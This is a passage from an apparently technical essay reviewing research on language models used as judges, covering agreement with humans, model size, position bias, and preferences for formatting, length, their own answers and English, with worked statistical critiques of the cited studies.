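Even the best kappa, 0.25, is low. This is partly because the experts scored 95% of the replies 1 or 2 out of 5 for coherence, which left few clear differences for any judge to find. On suitability, the quality closest to helpfulness, no judge's kappa exceeded 0.04 for replies to the same post.

Larger models agreed with one another much more than with the experts. On coherence, OLMo 2 32B had an average kappa of 0.72 with the large judges, 0.48 with the medium ones and 0.44 with the small ones, but only 0.21 with the experts. Several large judges may therefore give the same verdict without agreeing any more closely with people.

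Alali and colleagues also converted each judge's separate scores into pairwise verdicts. For Qwen 2.5 72B on coherence, this raised kappa from 0.25 to 0.35. Across all 144 combinations of judge, prompt and quality, neither separate scoring nor direct comparison was significantly better. The test favours separate scoring because the experts' preferences also came from separate scores, and because about half of the pairs were ties, which judges tend to avoid when they compare directly.

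### Can a small judge match a large one?

A small judge can match a large one when it has a reference answer, provided it isn't too small. *Judge's Verdict* (Han, Titericz and colleagues, 2025) tested 54 pointwise judges by having them score 1,994 answers against a reference. Three experts did the same task and had an average kappa of 0.80 with one another. The top group contained 27 judges, with kappas from 0.75 to 0.81. To qualify, a judge needed a correlation of at least 0.80 with the experts' average score and a kappa no more than one standard deviation below the experts' average. That standard deviation comes from only three pairs of experts, so the boundary is rather arbitrary.

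Size made little difference among the top models. Llama 3.1 405B had a kappa of 0.79, the 70B version 0.80 and Gemma 3 27B 0.81. Agreement fell sharply among smaller models, from 0.73 for Llama 3.1 8B to 0.63 for Llama 3.2 3B and 0.005 for Llama 3.2 1B, which is no better than chance. Model generation also mattered, since a 4B Qwen3 model (0.75) scored well above Qwen 2.5 7B (0.53) and slightly above GPT-4o (0.73).

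Han and colleagues conclude that training strategies matter more than the number of parameters. Their results fit that explanation, but they didn't compare models that differed only in training. The reference probably also narrows the gap between large and small models, just as references helped weak judges most on open-ended tasks. I would not expect Qwen3 4B to match much larger models on hard questions without a reference or time to reason.

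Tiwari (2026), in *When Consistency Does Not Mean Reliability*, tested two small judges without reference answers, and they did much worse. Llama 3 8B and Qwen 2.5 7B scored 300 responses from a very small GPT-2 model on a scale from 0 to 100. Their correlations with the average scores of nine people were 0.28 and 0.34, although the people's scores correlated at 0.97 on average. Both judges were highly consistent. Llama gave the same score in all three runs for 97.3% of the responses, and Qwen for 92.3%.

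This study had no larger judge, so it can't show that size was the problem. A model with 124 million parameters also writes mostly poor answers, and a high correlation is harder to achieve when the answers vary little in quality. On maths, Llama's correlation was 0.03 and Qwen's was 0.51, although the two models are almost the same size. With 60 responses per subject, that gap is probably too large to be due to chance. On writing, where there is no right answer, both correlations were low (0.16 for Llama and 0.13 for Qwen).

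### Do larger models judge better because they know the answer?

The advantage of larger models may come from their ability to answer more questions themselves. Tan, Zhuang and colleagues (2024) built *JudgeBench* on a similar idea, that a model will struggle to tell its right answers from its wrong ones if it can't reliably answer the question. They had GPT-4o answer hard questions several times and kept the ones it got right only some of the time. This produced 350 pairs, each with one correct and one incorrect response, covering general knowledge, reasoning, maths and coding. Both responses in a pair come from the same model, so their style gives few clues about which is correct.

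GPT-4o judged these pairs only slightly better than guessing would. This fits the explanation but is weak evidence for it, because the researchers had chosen questions on which GPT-4o was unreliable, and they acknowledge that the pairs may be unusually hard for that model. A pair also counted as wrong if the judge changed its choice when the responses swapped places, so tossing a coin for each verdict would score only 25%.

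Judges have since improved a lot. Kimi K3 scored 93.5% on a larger set of JudgeBench pairs, but it judged each pair in only one order, which is more lenient. Its score therefore isn't directly comparable with the 2024 scores, though the lenient scoring can't explain most of the rise from near chance to over 90%.

Lin, Wei and colleagues (2025), in *Do Before You Judge*, tested the explanation question by question. Eleven models answered questions themselves and then marked answers by three weaker models right or wrong. Overall, models that answered more accurately also judged better. Each model also judged better on questions it had answered correctly. On MMLU-Pro, a set of hard multiple-choice questions, Llama 3.1 405B's judgments had an F1 of 0.89 on the questions it had answered correctly and 0.33 on the rest.

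That gap looks like strong support, but it could arise without any ability to judge. Questions that one model answers correctly are often easy for the others too, so most of the answers it has to mark are right. If a share p of them is right, a judge that accepts everything has

F1 = 2p/(1 + p)

This gives 0.89 when 80% of the answers are right and 0.33 when 20% are. The judges leaned towards accepting answers. On MMLU-Pro, the share of answers that Llama 3.1 405B accepted was 20 percentage points higher than the share that were right.

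Lin and colleagues therefore calculated a partial correlation, which removes the linear effect of whether the answer being marked was right:

r(G,J|A) = (r(G,J) − r(G,A) × r(J,A)) / √((1 − r(G,A)²)(1 − r(J,A)²))

G is 1 if the judge answered the question correctly, J is 1 if it graded the other model's answer correctly, and A is 1 if that answer was right. Each r is an ordinary correlation. Across 33 combinations of model and dataset, the result was below 0.3 in 25 cases and never above 0.5. They conclude that the ability to judge is largely independent of the ability to answer.

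The partial correlation of 0.28 for Llama 3.1 405B on MMLU-Pro is modest, but I think it goes too far to conclude that answering questions and judging answers are nearly unrelated abilities. Two yes-or-no variables can only be perfectly correlated if both are "yes" equally often. Suppose a model answers 60% of questions correctly (G) and judges 80% of answers correctly (J). Even if it never misjudges an answer to a question it can solve, the ordinary correlation between G and J is only 0.61.

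Pairwise tests give clearer evidence because each pair can contain one right and one wrong response, so a judge can't accept both. Krumdick and colleagues' judges did much worse on questions they couldn't answer themselves. Supplying the correct answer closed most of the gap, so missing knowledge must have been a large part of the problem, though some of those questions may also have been harder to judge.

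Models can misjudge an answer even when they know the correct one. On MMLU-Pro questions they had answered correctly, strong models such as Llama 3.1 405B scored only around 60% when the answer they had to grade was wrong. When Lin and colleagues gave each model its own answer as a reference, the partial correlation rose above 0.5 in 22 of the 33 cases, as expected if the models had known the answer but hadn't always used it. On MMLU-Pro, giving a model its own answer improved its judging only if it could answer more than about half the questions.

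### What does this predict for helpfulness?

If larger models judge better mainly because they have learned more answers, size should help much less when both candidates are true. Once a model has learned what W stands for, more knowledge of chemistry doesn't help it compare two hints for tungsten, because the comparison depends on which hint would help the reader more.

The JudgeProfile results fit this prediction. Gemma 4 31B was 21.4 points more accurate than Gemma 3 27B on JudgeBench, but only 1.7 points more accurate on human labels. Llama 4 Scout and Qwen3.5 397B were both 63.1% accurate on human labels, although Qwen was 26 points ahead on JudgeBench.

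Disagreement among people would also make gains on human labels look smaller. If a share e of the labels goes against the majority view, a judge that matches the majority with probability t has a measured accuracy of

e + (1 − 2e)t

With e at 30%, a perfect judge would score 70%, and a real gain of 10 points would show up as 4. But noise can't account for all of the difference between the two Gemma models. To shrink a gain of 21.4 points to 1.7, e would have to be about 46%. A perfect judge would then score only 54%, yet Kimi K3 scored 67.6%. The newer Gemma must have improved far more at recognising correct answers than at predicting what people like.

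The most relevant of the 17 datasets is probably HelpSteer2, whose annotators rate helpfulness among other qualities. Qwen3.5's accuracy on it was 62.0% at 2B parameters, 72.4% at 4B, 76.4% at 27B and 73.1% at 397B, and Kimi K3 scored 76.0%. On SHP, which infers preferences from Reddit votes, the 2B model scored 55.8% and Kimi K3 only 59.6%. For hints, I therefore expect agreement to improve clearly up to perhaps 30B parameters and very little after that.

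A larger model may interpret both responses correctly and still fail to predict which qualities a particular group of people values. Cao and colleagues had their judges compare responses on 87 qualities, such as clarity and level of detail. When 19 judges compared two home workout plans, they split eight to eleven on which was better. Yet all 19 rated the second plan more specific, and all 18 that gave a consistent verdict on insight rated the first more insightful. Across the whole collection, two judges that chose different winners still agreed on 85.9% of these narrower comparisons. That figure overstates agreement, because it includes only the roughly one in five comparisons on which each judge's verdict stayed the same when the responses were swapped, but it suggests that judges often differ more in their priorities than in what they detect.

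The researchers then used labelled pairs from each dataset to learn how much weight to give each judge's verdicts on individual qualities. With only six qualities per dataset, this raised Qwen3.5 9B's agreement with people from 66.7% to 70.9%, above the 69.1% that the 397B model scored without the weighting. The method needs 12 model calls for each new pair, to judge six qualities in both orders, and the researchers chose the qualities and weights using about 35,000 labelled pairs. A version with all 87 qualities reached 70.8% with only 256 labels per dataset. Someone who already has a competent judge of helpfulness may therefore gain more by collecting a few hundred human preferences than by switching to a much larger model.

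## Does the order of the two candidates change the verdict?

Cao and colleagues had to leave out many of their comparisons of individual qualities because the judges changed their answers when the responses swapped places. Such reversals can be a sign of position bias.

Researchers measure this bias with an order swap. If the judge never calls a tie, each pair has three possible results. The judge picks the same candidate in both orders, picks whichever candidate comes first, or picks whichever comes second. Let F be the share of pairs on which it picks first place both times, and S the share on which it picks second place both times. Then

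consistency = 1 − F − S

share of first-place choices = 1/2 + (F − S)/2

A researcher needs both figures. With F at 20% and S at 0, a judge is 80% consistent and picks the first candidate in 60% of its verdicts. With F and S both at 10%, it is just as consistent but favors neither position overall, because half of its reversals favor each position.

A judge that always picks the second response has a consistency of 0. It is right in one of the two orders on every pair, so its accuracy averaged over both orders is 50%. With only one order per pair, its accuracy depends on which position holds the better response. RewardBench stores the better response first, so this judge would score 0% and one that always picked the first response would score 100%. Norman and colleagues therefore randomised the order.

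### A simple model of position bias

The log-odds of a probability p are ln(p/(1 − p)), which is 0 at 50% and positive above it. Cai, Fan and colleagues (2026), in *DIAL*, add one term to the Bradley–Terry model:

log-odds of choosing the first candidate = d + b

Here d is the judge's estimate of the first candidate's quality minus its estimate of the second's, and b is the judge's position term. A positive b favours the candidate shown first, and a negative b favours the one shown second. Swapping the candidates reverses the sign of d but does not change b.

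Take the judge that gave the light bulb hint a 90% chance of winning in one order and 40% in the other. These figures fit a quality lead of 0.9 for the light bulb and a position term of −1.3:

- Light bulb second: the log-odds of choosing the heavy stone hint are −0.9 − 1.3 = −2.2, so the light bulb has a 90% chance.
- Light bulb first: the log-odds of choosing it are 0.9 − 1.3 = −0.4, so it has a 40% chance.

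The log-odds that the judge prefers the light bulb are 2.2 in one order and −0.4 in the other. The position term helps the light bulb in one order and hurts it equally in the other, so averaging the two log-odds cancels its effect. The average, 0.9, is the light bulb's true lead and corresponds to a 71% chance of winning. The written verdicts alone would most likely show a tie, with one win for each candidate.

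Averaging the two probabilities gives 65% instead of 71%. Under this model, both averages always pick the same winner, so the difference matters only when the researcher wants the size of the lead. Cai and colleagues point out that averaged probabilities generally don't fit any single set of Bradley–Terry scores. But the error can be small. If three hints are spaced 0.9 apart, the averaged probability is 65% for neighbours and 79% for the best against the worst. Scores fitted to the neighbours would predict 78% for the best against the worst.

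Under this model, position bias matters most for close pairs, because swapping the order changes the judge's likelier choice only if the quality gap is smaller than the position term. With a position term of 1.3, a hint that leads by 0.9 will probably lose in the position the judge disfavors, while one that leads by 3 will probably win in either position.

### What did the early tests find?

Wang, Li and colleagues (2023), in *Large Language Models are not Fair Evaluators*, had ChatGPT compare its own answers to 80 questions with those of Vicuna-13B. Vicuna won 2.5% of the time when its answer came first and 82.5% when it came second. GPT-4 instead favored the answer shown first, with Vicuna winning 51.3% of the time in first place and 23.8% in second. Swapping the order changed ChatGPT's verdict on 66 of the 80 questions and GPT-4's on 37.

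"Judging LLM-as-a-Judge with MT-Bench and Chatbot Arena" (Zheng et al.) made the test harder in the same year. GPT-3.5 wrote both answers to each question, so neither had a systematic advantage. The table gives the results for three judges, all now obsolete.

| Judge | Consistent | Favoured first place | Favoured second place |
|---|---|---|---|
| Claude v1 | 23.8% | 75.0% | 0.0% |
| GPT-3.5 | 46.2% | 50.0% | 1.2% |
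| GPT-4 | 65.0% | 30.0% | 5.0% |

Part of Claude's bias came from the labels "Assistant A" and "Assistant B". When the researchers renamed them, Claude's consistency rose to 56.2%, and it favoured the second answer more often than the first.

Both studies found much less position bias when one candidate was clearly better. GPT-4 was 67.5% consistent when it compared GPT-3.5 with Claude v1, but 98.8% consistent when it compared GPT-3.5 with the much weaker LLaMA-13B. In Wang, Li and colleagues' test, its verdict changed with the order on only four of 80 questions when Vicuna's opponent was the weaker Alpaca-13B. GPT-4 was also more consistent on maths and coding (86% each) than on writing (42%) and the humanities (36%). This could mean it has less position bias on maths, or only that it judges maths answers to be further apart in quality.

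Shi, Ma and colleagues (2025) tested 15 judges on about 150,000 comparisons. (Their paper shares the name *Judging the Judges* with the 2024 study of how models mark answers.) They measured consistency, the lean towards one position, and how often a judge repeats its verdict when nothing changes. *Reward Modeling for Reinforcement Learning-Based LLM Reasoning* (2026) summarises their main result as a bias that varies by task and is strongest when the quality gap is small. According to *Am I More Pointwise or Pairwise?* (2026), a difference in length between the candidates had no significant effect.

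### How biased are current judges?

Some recent models show almost no preference for either position on MT-Bench, even without reasoning. In Norman and colleagues' tests, which ended in April 2026, the share of verdicts for the answer shown first was within half a percentage point of an even split for Gemini 2.5 Pro, Claude Opus 4.6 and Kimi K2.5. It was 8.3 points away for GPT-5.4 and 12.5 for Gemini 2.5 Flash, so a recent model from a well-known developer can still favor one position.

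This measure can mistake ties for bias. A judge that calls 10% of pairs ties and divides the rest evenly picks first place 45% of the time, which looks like a lean of 5 points. Llama 3.3 70B had a lean of 5.7 points. Without ties, that lean would require it to reverse itself on at least 11.4% of pairs, but its measured rate was 7.7%, so ties account for some of the lean. They may also account for part of the 19-point figure for Qwen 3 8B.

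Judges usually changed their verdicts more often on harder pairs. The median judge changed its verdict after a swap on 9% of MT-Bench pairs and 17% of the harder JudgeBench pairs, where Llama 3.3 70B's rate rose to 25.3%. Claude Opus 4.6 and Gemini 3.1 Pro changed their verdicts less often on JudgeBench than on MT-Bench, perhaps because they could usually identify the correct answer.

Very small judges can have a much stronger position bias. Cao and colleagues found that Qwen3.5 0.8B and 2B chose the second response about 80% of the time when comparing individual qualities, even though each response appeared equally often in first and second place. If ties didn't affect that figure, the models must have chosen the second response in both orders for at least 60% of pairs. The result doesn't directly show how biased their overall verdicts were.

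Two studies from November 2026 show how much the bias depends on what the judge is asked. *PRIMEAPE* (2026) reports that, averaged over its judges, 64.8% of verdicts stayed the same when the candidates were swapped, while 15.0% favoured whichever came first and 4.2% whichever came second. The share that stayed the same ranged from 59.1% in Norwegian to 73.4% in Urdu. In *FiRE* (2026), which tests judges of translations, GPT-4o gave the same verdict in both orders 71.5% of the time on fluency but only 51.5% on consistency of style. On style it chose the first translation 70% of the time, so nearly all of its reversals came from favouring first place. DeepSeek-R1 gave the same verdict 81% of the time on fluency and chose the first and second translations almost equally often, so its reversals went both ways.

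Even the direction of a judge's position bias can change with the task. *BayesJudge* (2026) fits a position term for three judges of news summaries, and reports −0.11 for DeepSeek-V4-Flash, −0.57 for GPT-4o mini and −2.35 for Claude Haiku 4.5. If these are on the log-odds scale used above, Haiku would choose the second of two equally good summaries 91% of the time. On MT-Bench, however, Norman and colleagues found that the rate at which Haiku chose the first answer was only 4.1 percentage points from 50%. A researcher who has measured a judge's position term on chatbot answers should measure it again before using the judge for hints.

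Longer reasoning may remove much of the position bias. *On the Position Bias of Large Language Models* (2026) reports that position bias is generally more severe in models with fewer than 32 billion parameters, and that thinking mode nearly eliminates it. The study covers position effects in language models generally, not pairwise judging, so its findings may not apply to judges.

### Is a reversal caused by position or by chance?

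A judge may give a different verdict after a swap simply because it would have done so on any second run. To separate the two causes, the researcher has to repeat each order. Let p₁ be the chance that the light bulb wins when it comes first, and p₂ the chance when it comes second. The probability that two runs disagree is

same order, averaged over the two orders: p₁(1 − p₁) + p₂(1 − p₂)

opposite orders: p₁(1 − p₂) + p₂(1 − p₁)

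If a judge picks a given candidate with probability p₁ in one order and p₂ in the other, the disagreement rate is (p₁ − p₂)² higher between runs in opposite orders than between runs in the same order. This difference is zero if order has no effect. With p₁ at 40% and p₂ at 90%, two runs disagree 58% of the time in opposite orders and, averaged over the two orders, 33% of the time in the same order. Position therefore adds 25 percentage points, and more than half of the disagreement between opposite-order runs would have occurred without a swap.

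Yagubyan's *The Coin Flip Judge?* is harder to interpret because it randomised the order between runs, so its 13.6% average rate of minority verdicts combines the effects of chance and order. Setting the temperature to 0 helps to separate them, because it removes most of the randomness but not position bias. This cut the rate from 13.3% to 2.8% for GPT-4o mini and from 13.9% to 7.9% for GPT-4.1 mini. If the order still varied in those runs, most of GPT-4o mini's instability was chance. GPT-4.1 mini still had a 50% rate on one question, as would a judge that always picked the same position. Yagubyan attributes the remaining instability to small variations in how the provider's system runs the model, but order could explain some of it.

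Yagubyan also reports that GPT-4o mini preferred the first response on 21 of 29 questions. This is weak evidence of position bias, because "response A" was always GPT-4o mini's own answer. If the order really changed between runs, a steady majority for that answer could reflect the answer's content or the model's preference for its own answers.

Repeating a comparison in the same order is a cleaner test of chance. In *Pinned and Still Unstable*, Ayyagari (2026) ran four judges ten times on identical prompts at temperature 0. Two runs of Gemini 2.5 Pro disagreed on 4.9% of comparisons on the Arena-Hard benchmark, counting changes to or from a tie. These disagreements were concentrated in roughly one in eight comparisons, on which two runs disagreed about 40% of the time. Two runs of Claude Haiku 4.5 disagreed on only 0.13% of comparisons, although it had the strongest position bias of the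 three judges in *BayesJudge*. Repeating a comparison in one order would therefore reveal almost nothing about that bias.

In a pilot test with 80 prompts, Ayyagari swapped the answers and found that Haiku's verdicts were about equally unstable in both orders (2.86% and 2.89%) and that the same model won overall each time. Ayyagari concludes that this rules out position bias for that pair of models, but equal instability doesn't show that the verdicts were the same. A judge that always chose the first answer would have no instability in either order. The matching overall winner is better evidence, but one model was clearly stronger, so a moderate bias could have changed many close verdicts without changing the winner. Ayyagari acknowledges that bias could remain on closer pairs.

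### What should a researcher do with split verdicts?

Suppose people have a clear preference on each of 100 pairs. A judge agrees with them in both orders on 60 pairs, disagrees in both orders on 10, and changes its verdict with the order on the other 30 (the split pairs). The table shows what a researcher would report under different rules. For the last row, suppose also that the judge's average log-odds favour the candidate people prefer on 65% of the split pairs.

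| Rule | Reported accuracy | Pairs counted | Model calls |
|---|---|---|---|
| Use one random order | 75% on average | 100 | 100 |
| Give split pairs half a point | 75% | 100 | 200 |
| Call split pairs ties, with no credit | 60% | 100 | 200 |
| Drop split pairs | 86% | 70 | 200 |
| Average the log-odds | about 80% | 100 | 200 |

Every row of the table uses the same judge. Dropping the split pairs gives the highest agreement figure, as excluding ties does. Of about 3,060 votes from Chatbot Arena, Zheng and colleagues' no-ties figures cover 1,944 for GPT-4 but only 1,475 for Claude v1, although the two judges' reported agreement was similar. The excluded votes include ordinary ties as well as split verdicts. Researchers who drop pairs should report how many remain.

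Judging each pair in both orders and giving each candidate half a point when the verdicts differ takes twice as many judgments as using one random order, and it doesn't raise expected accuracy. It does remove the randomness of picking one order, and it identifies the pairs whose verdict depends on the order. Calling those pairs ties is more cautious and makes sense when naming the wrong winner would do more harm than naming none. Averaging the judge's log-odds across the two orders can improve the verdicts themselves, but it requires access to the model's probabilities, and it cancels the effect of position completely only if that effect is the same in both orders.

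Wang, Li and colleagues tested whether averaging scores across both orders improved agreement with human labels. They had the judge score both answers in each of six runs per question, then averaged the scores. GPT-4's accuracy was 60.9% with all six runs in one order and 62.5% with three in each. ChatGPT's rose from 55.6% to 58.7%. Both setups used six runs, so there was no reason to use only one order, but on 80 questions these gains amount to only one to three questions.

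Brief written reasoning makes averaging less useful and also seems to make reversals more extreme. Wang, Zhang and Choi found that asking for a verdict without reasoning always reduced the mean squared difference between the judgments in the two orders, a measure that gives extra weight to large reversals.

Using one random order per pair requires only one judgement per pair, and it can work for a ranking with many comparisons if each model's answers appear first about as often as second. *Accounting for Bias Enables Sustainable LLM Evaluation* (2026) analyses MT-Bench data that lacked this balance. Judges favoured the answer shown second overall, and Claude v1's answers appeared second far more often than LLaMA-13B's, so part of Claude's apparent ability came from the order. Collecting more data with the same imbalance would not have fixed this.

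A researcher can also estimate the position term, b, without having the judge compare every pair in both orders. Suppose a judge compares hint X with Y, Y with Z, and Z with X, seeing the first-named hint first each time. Adding the three log-odds cancels the quality differences and leaves 3b. Cai and colleagues prove a general version of this result. With five hints, ten calls could in principle be enough instead of 20, but only if b is constant across pairs and the researcher has the judge's probabilities or enough verdicts to estimate them.

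Telling the judge to ignore the order seems to have little effect. ChatGPT reversed its verdict on 66 of 80 questions when the candidates were swapped, even though the prompt told it to ignore their order. Zheng and colleagues also tried a shorter prompt without the warning or the request for an explanation. Consistency fell from 65.0% to 62.5% for GPT-4, from 46.2% to 38.8% for GPT-3.5 and from 23.8% to 22.5% for Claude v1, though the missing explanation may account for some of the drop. Adding three worked examples helped GPT-4 more, raising its consistency to 77.5%, but shifted GPT-3.5's bias from the first answer to the second.

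Another option is to train the bias away by showing the judge each pair in both orders, with the labels swapped to match, as Zhu, Wang and Wang did in *JudgeLM* (2023). They object that judging each pair twice doubles the computation and leaves the judge as biased as before. Training could be worthwhile for someone who judges millions of pairs, but the judge is then no longer zero-shot.

For a small dataset, it may be better to send the unstable pairs to people. Wang, Li and colleagues selected the 20% of questions on which the judge's verdicts varied most across runs and orders, and replaced those verdicts with the majority view of human annotators. GPT-4's accuracy rose from 62.5% to 73.8%, and the cost rose from $6.38 to $23.10. The gain is partly built in, because accuracy was measured against the same human majority, which made the 16 replaced verdicts correct by definition. But the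 increase of nine questions means that GPT-4 had been wrong on about 56% of the selected questions and 33% of the rest, so its instability helped identify its errors.

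## Which features other than helpfulness sway the judge?

Swapping the order of the two answers can cancel much of a judge's position bias, but not a preference for longer answers, because the swap doesn't change their lengths. Unlike position, length is also something a reader may have good reason to care about.

### When is a preference a bias?

Suppose a judge prefers an answer about tungsten in bullet points to one in plain paragraphs. To find out whether the bullet points are the reason, a researcher can write the same content both ways and ask the judge again. A common way to score the result is

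b = share of verdicts for the version with the feature − share for the version without it

The score runs from −1 to 1, and 0 means no overall lean. If the judge never calls a tie, a score of 0.4 means it picks the bulleted version 70% of the time.

A high score still doesn't prove bias, because readers may find bullet points easier to follow, and a judge that ignored them would then predict helpfulness less accurately. To measure bias, the researcher has to show the same pairs to people and count only the part of the judge's preference that people don't share.

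Some features are easier than others to vary without changing an answer's quality. Researchers can remove bullet points without changing a word, but making an answer longer nearly always adds content.

### Do judges prefer formatted answers?

Soumik (2026), in a third paper called *Judging the Judges*, tested five judges on 50 pairs. Each pair had the same content in plain prose and in Markdown, a simple markup for headings, bullet points and bold text, and each judge saw the pairs in both orders. The table shows the scores from this test and scores for length. Its last column gives the correlation between length and verdict that Norman and colleagues found for the same five models.

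| Judge | Markdown | Longer answer, plain prompt | Longer answer, combined prompt | Norman: correlation with length |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | +0.76 | +0.40 | +0.32 | 0.0025 |
| Gemini 2.5 Flash | +0.72 | +0.24 | +0.36 | 0.0009 |
| Claude Sonnet 4 | +0.68 | −0.12 | +0.14 | 0.0035 |
| Llama 3.3 70B | +0.40 | +0.44 | +0.56 | 0.0011 |
| GPT-4o | +0.10 | −0.04 | +0.28 | 0.0031 |

Every judge favored Markdown, four of them strongly. Position had less effect when both answers were identical, with no judge's position score above 0.04, though that may be because identical answers are easy to call a tie. The tests date from 2025, so none of these judges is a current model.

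Two people then compared 30 of the pairs and chose Markdown 57% of the time. On the same pairs, Gemini 2.5 Pro chose it 97% of the time, Flash 90%, Claude 83%, Llama 73% and GPT-4o 53%. Soumik concludes that GPT-4o's preference is in line with people's and that the other four judges are biased.

Llama's score on these pairs is +0.70, compared with +0.13 for the two people and +0.13 for GPT-4o. Its 73% looks fairly close to the human figure, but its score is higher because it called most of the remaining pairs ties and chose plain prose only 3% of the time.

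The human check is small, and the two people agreed on only 53% of pairs. One of them, Soumik, knew what the test was for and could see which answer had the formatting. Even so, the margin of error on the human figure is about 13 points, much less than the gap for the Gemini models.

The preference for Markdown also depended on the topic. Claude chose Markdown every time for maths and factual questions, but showed no preference in creative writing. Lists and headings suit a technical explanation better than a story, so some of the judges' preference may be legitimate. Testing this would require human choices for each topic, and 30 pairs are too few to split by topic.

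### Do judges prefer longer answers?

To test the effect of length, Soumik had Gemini 2.5 Flash expand 50 short answers without adding new facts. The originals averaged 64 words and the expansions 178. Llama and the two Gemini models preferred the longer text, while Claude and GPT-4o slightly preferred the shorter.

The difference in sign is uncertain. With 50 pairs and few ties, a score has a standard error of up to 0.14. Claude's −0.12 could come from choosing the longer answer 22 times and the shorter one 28 times, which is well within chance. The evidence that Llama and Gemini 2.5 Pro prefer longer answers is much stronger.

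It is unclear whether that preference is a bias, because no people judged these pairs. Soumik treats the added text as filler, but elaboration can help a reader even if it contains no new facts. The "expansion" was also shorter than the original in about a third of the pairs, so the longer text wasn't always the padded one.

Each pair in a second set of 25 had a complete answer of about 485 words and a version cut to about 40% of that length. The five judges chose the complete answer in 88% to 100% of pairs, so Claude and GPT-4o don't simply choose the shorter answer. The result is weaker evidence about the other three, since a judge that always chose the longer text would score 100%.

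Norman and colleagues measured length bias on MT-Bench as the Pearson correlation between the difference in the two answers' lengths and the judge's verdict. The correlation was below 0.011 for all 21 judges, which is why they don't recommend a separate check for length. All five of Soumik's judges were among the 21, so the choice of models can't explain why the two studies disagree.

How often a judge picks the longer answer depends partly on the test pairs. Suppose a judge picks the longer of two equally good answers 70% of the time, a shift of 0.85 in log-odds. On MT-Bench, one answer is often clearly better, so a shift this small rarely changes the verdict. If differences in quality have a standard deviation of 3 on the same scale and are unrelated to length, this judge picks the longer answer only about 60% of the time. If all the differences in length are also the same size, the correlation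 between the difference in length and the judge's choice is about 0.2.

That is half the original 0.4, but still about 20 times the largest value Norman and colleagues found. Answers on MT-Bench may differ less in length than those in Soumik's pairs, which would reduce the value further. Longer answers could also be worse on average, which would hide a judge's preference for them. But it would be a remarkable coincidence if this brought 21 judges that behave differently so close to zero.

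The correlations are smaller than chance alone would usually produce. If length and verdict were unrelated, a correlation from 2,391 pairs judged in both orders would have a standard error of at least 1/√4,782, or about 0.014, yet 17 of the 21 values are below 0.005.

The near-zero values may be an artifact of how the two orders were combined. Swapping two answers reverses the sign of their length difference. If the calculation reverses that sign but still records the verdict by candidate, the two orders cancel, and any consistent judge gets a correlation of zero. This is only a guess, but running both measures on the same verdicts would test it. Until then, the near-zero values are weak grounds for skipping a length check, especially for hints, since the better-ranked hints in WikiHint were slightly shorter.

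### Do judges favour their own answers?

Panickssery, Bowman and Feng reported in 2024 that language models can recognise their own outputs and tend to select them. But how often a judge chooses its own answers is poor evidence of bias, because a strong model's answers may be better. Yang, Hu and colleagues object in *Quantifying and Mitigating Self-Preference Bias of LLM Judges* (2026) that earlier measures often don't separate bias from answer quality.

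*Beyond the Surface* (Chen, Wang and colleagues, 2025) compares a judge's assessments of its own responses with "gold" judgments from three other models, which stand in for true quality. *Breaking the Mirror* provides a dataset that classifies cases of self-preference as valid or invalid.

Yang and colleagues instead look for pairs of equal quality. They had 20 models answer the same 100 questions, and GPT-5 and Gemini 2.5 Pro scored every answer from 0 to 10. Two answers to a question counted as equal if their average scores differed by no more than 0.25. Each of the 20 models then judged its own answers against equal ones from other models, in both orders. Self-preference is

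β = own-answer rate − baseline rate

The own-answer rate is the share of pairs on which the model chose its own answer in both orders. For the baseline, the model judged equal pairs written by two other models. The researchers designated one answer in each pair as the target and counted how often it won in both orders. The table shows eight of the 20 models.

| Judge | Own-answer rate | Baseline rate | β |
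|---|---|---|---|
| LongCat-Flash-Chat | 74.1% | 43.4% | +0.307 |
| DeepSeek-V3.2 | 56.6% | 34.1% | +0.226 |
| Gemma 3 12B | 59.8% | 41.8% | +0.181 |
| Gemma 3 27B | 56.8% | 41.6% | +0.152 |
| Grok 4 Fast | 37.3% | 33.7% | +0.035 |
| DeepSeek-V3-0324 | 39.5% | 37.1% | +0.024 |
| Llama 3.3 70B | 11.9% | 27.1% | −0.151 |
| Claude Sonnet 4.5 | 19.3% | 42.2% | −0.229 |

Eight models significantly favoured their own answers and nine significantly favoured other models' answers, so self-preference is a poor default assumption about a judge. Claude Sonnet 4.5, if used to judge a leaderboard, would rank its own answers too low.

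Yang and colleagues argue that subtracting the baseline removes a judge's general tastes, such as a liking for a certain style. It can't do this. The baseline treats each of the two answers as the target equally often, so a preference for one style raises the target's rate in one case and lowers it in the other. What remains is half the share of pairs on which the judge is consistent. (None of the 20 baseline rates exceeds 50%, as this implies.)

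A judge that always prefers the answer with more formatting will choose its own answers if they have the most formatting, even if it can't recognise its own writing. Its own-answer rate is then 100%, its baseline rate is 50% and β is +0.5. So β may combine a preference for the judge's own answers with a preference for the style in which it writes. Chen and colleagues found that response style influences self-preference.

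The definition of equal quality causes another problem. GPT-5's and Gemini's scores for the same answer differed by 0.54 points on average, more than twice the threshold for calling two answers unequal. LongCat may therefore be right to choose its own answers over supposedly equal ones if both scorers underrate them, and Claude may be right to reject its own if both scorers overrate them. Three experts who grouped answers of similar quality agreed with the automatic labels on 79.8% of pairs. This is respectable because the researchers deliberately chose difficult cases, but the remaining errors could still favour particular models.

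A better baseline would have other judges compare the same pairs. If LongCat chooses its own answers 74% of the time and other judges choose those answers 70% of the time, LongCat is hardly biased. If the other judges choose them only 40% of the time, it clearly is. Having people judge the pairs as well would show whether the other models' choices match readers' preferences.

Some of the reported values may not measure preference. Seven models failed a basic test of picking the better of two answers whose scores were at least 2.5 points apart. DeepSeek-R1 and Kimi K2 Thinking scored close to 50%, which is surprising for capable reasoning models. The prompt allowed only a single letter as a reply, so they may have struggled with the format.

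*Mitigating Self-Preference by Authorship Obfuscation* (Mahbub and Feng) tests whether judges prefer their own answers because they recognize them, by disguising who wrote each answer. Replacing a few words with synonyms reduced self-preference. Paraphrasing an answer to remove all traces of its style could reverse the preference, which suggests that judges respond to more than a few characteristic words. However, a paraphrase can also change an answer's quality, so a reversal is hard to interpret unless people compare the two versions.

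### Do judges prefer answers in English?

Self-preference may be part of a wider preference for familiar text. A standard measure of familiarity is perplexity, which is low when a model finds each successive token likely:

perplexity = exp(−(1/n) × Σ ln P(token))

Here n is the number of tokens, and each token's probability depends on the text before it. If a model gives every token a probability of 1/10, the perplexity is 10. A model tends to assign low perplexity to its own writing and to writing in a language that dominates its training data.

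*Fairness or Fluency?* (Zhou, Luo and colleagues, 2026) tested seven pairwise judges on multiple-choice questions professionally translated into 14 languages. When both answers were in the same language, accuracy was highest for European languages, lower for Asian ones and lowest for Swahili and Yoruba. The gap was smallest in maths and engineering, where the content depends less on culture.

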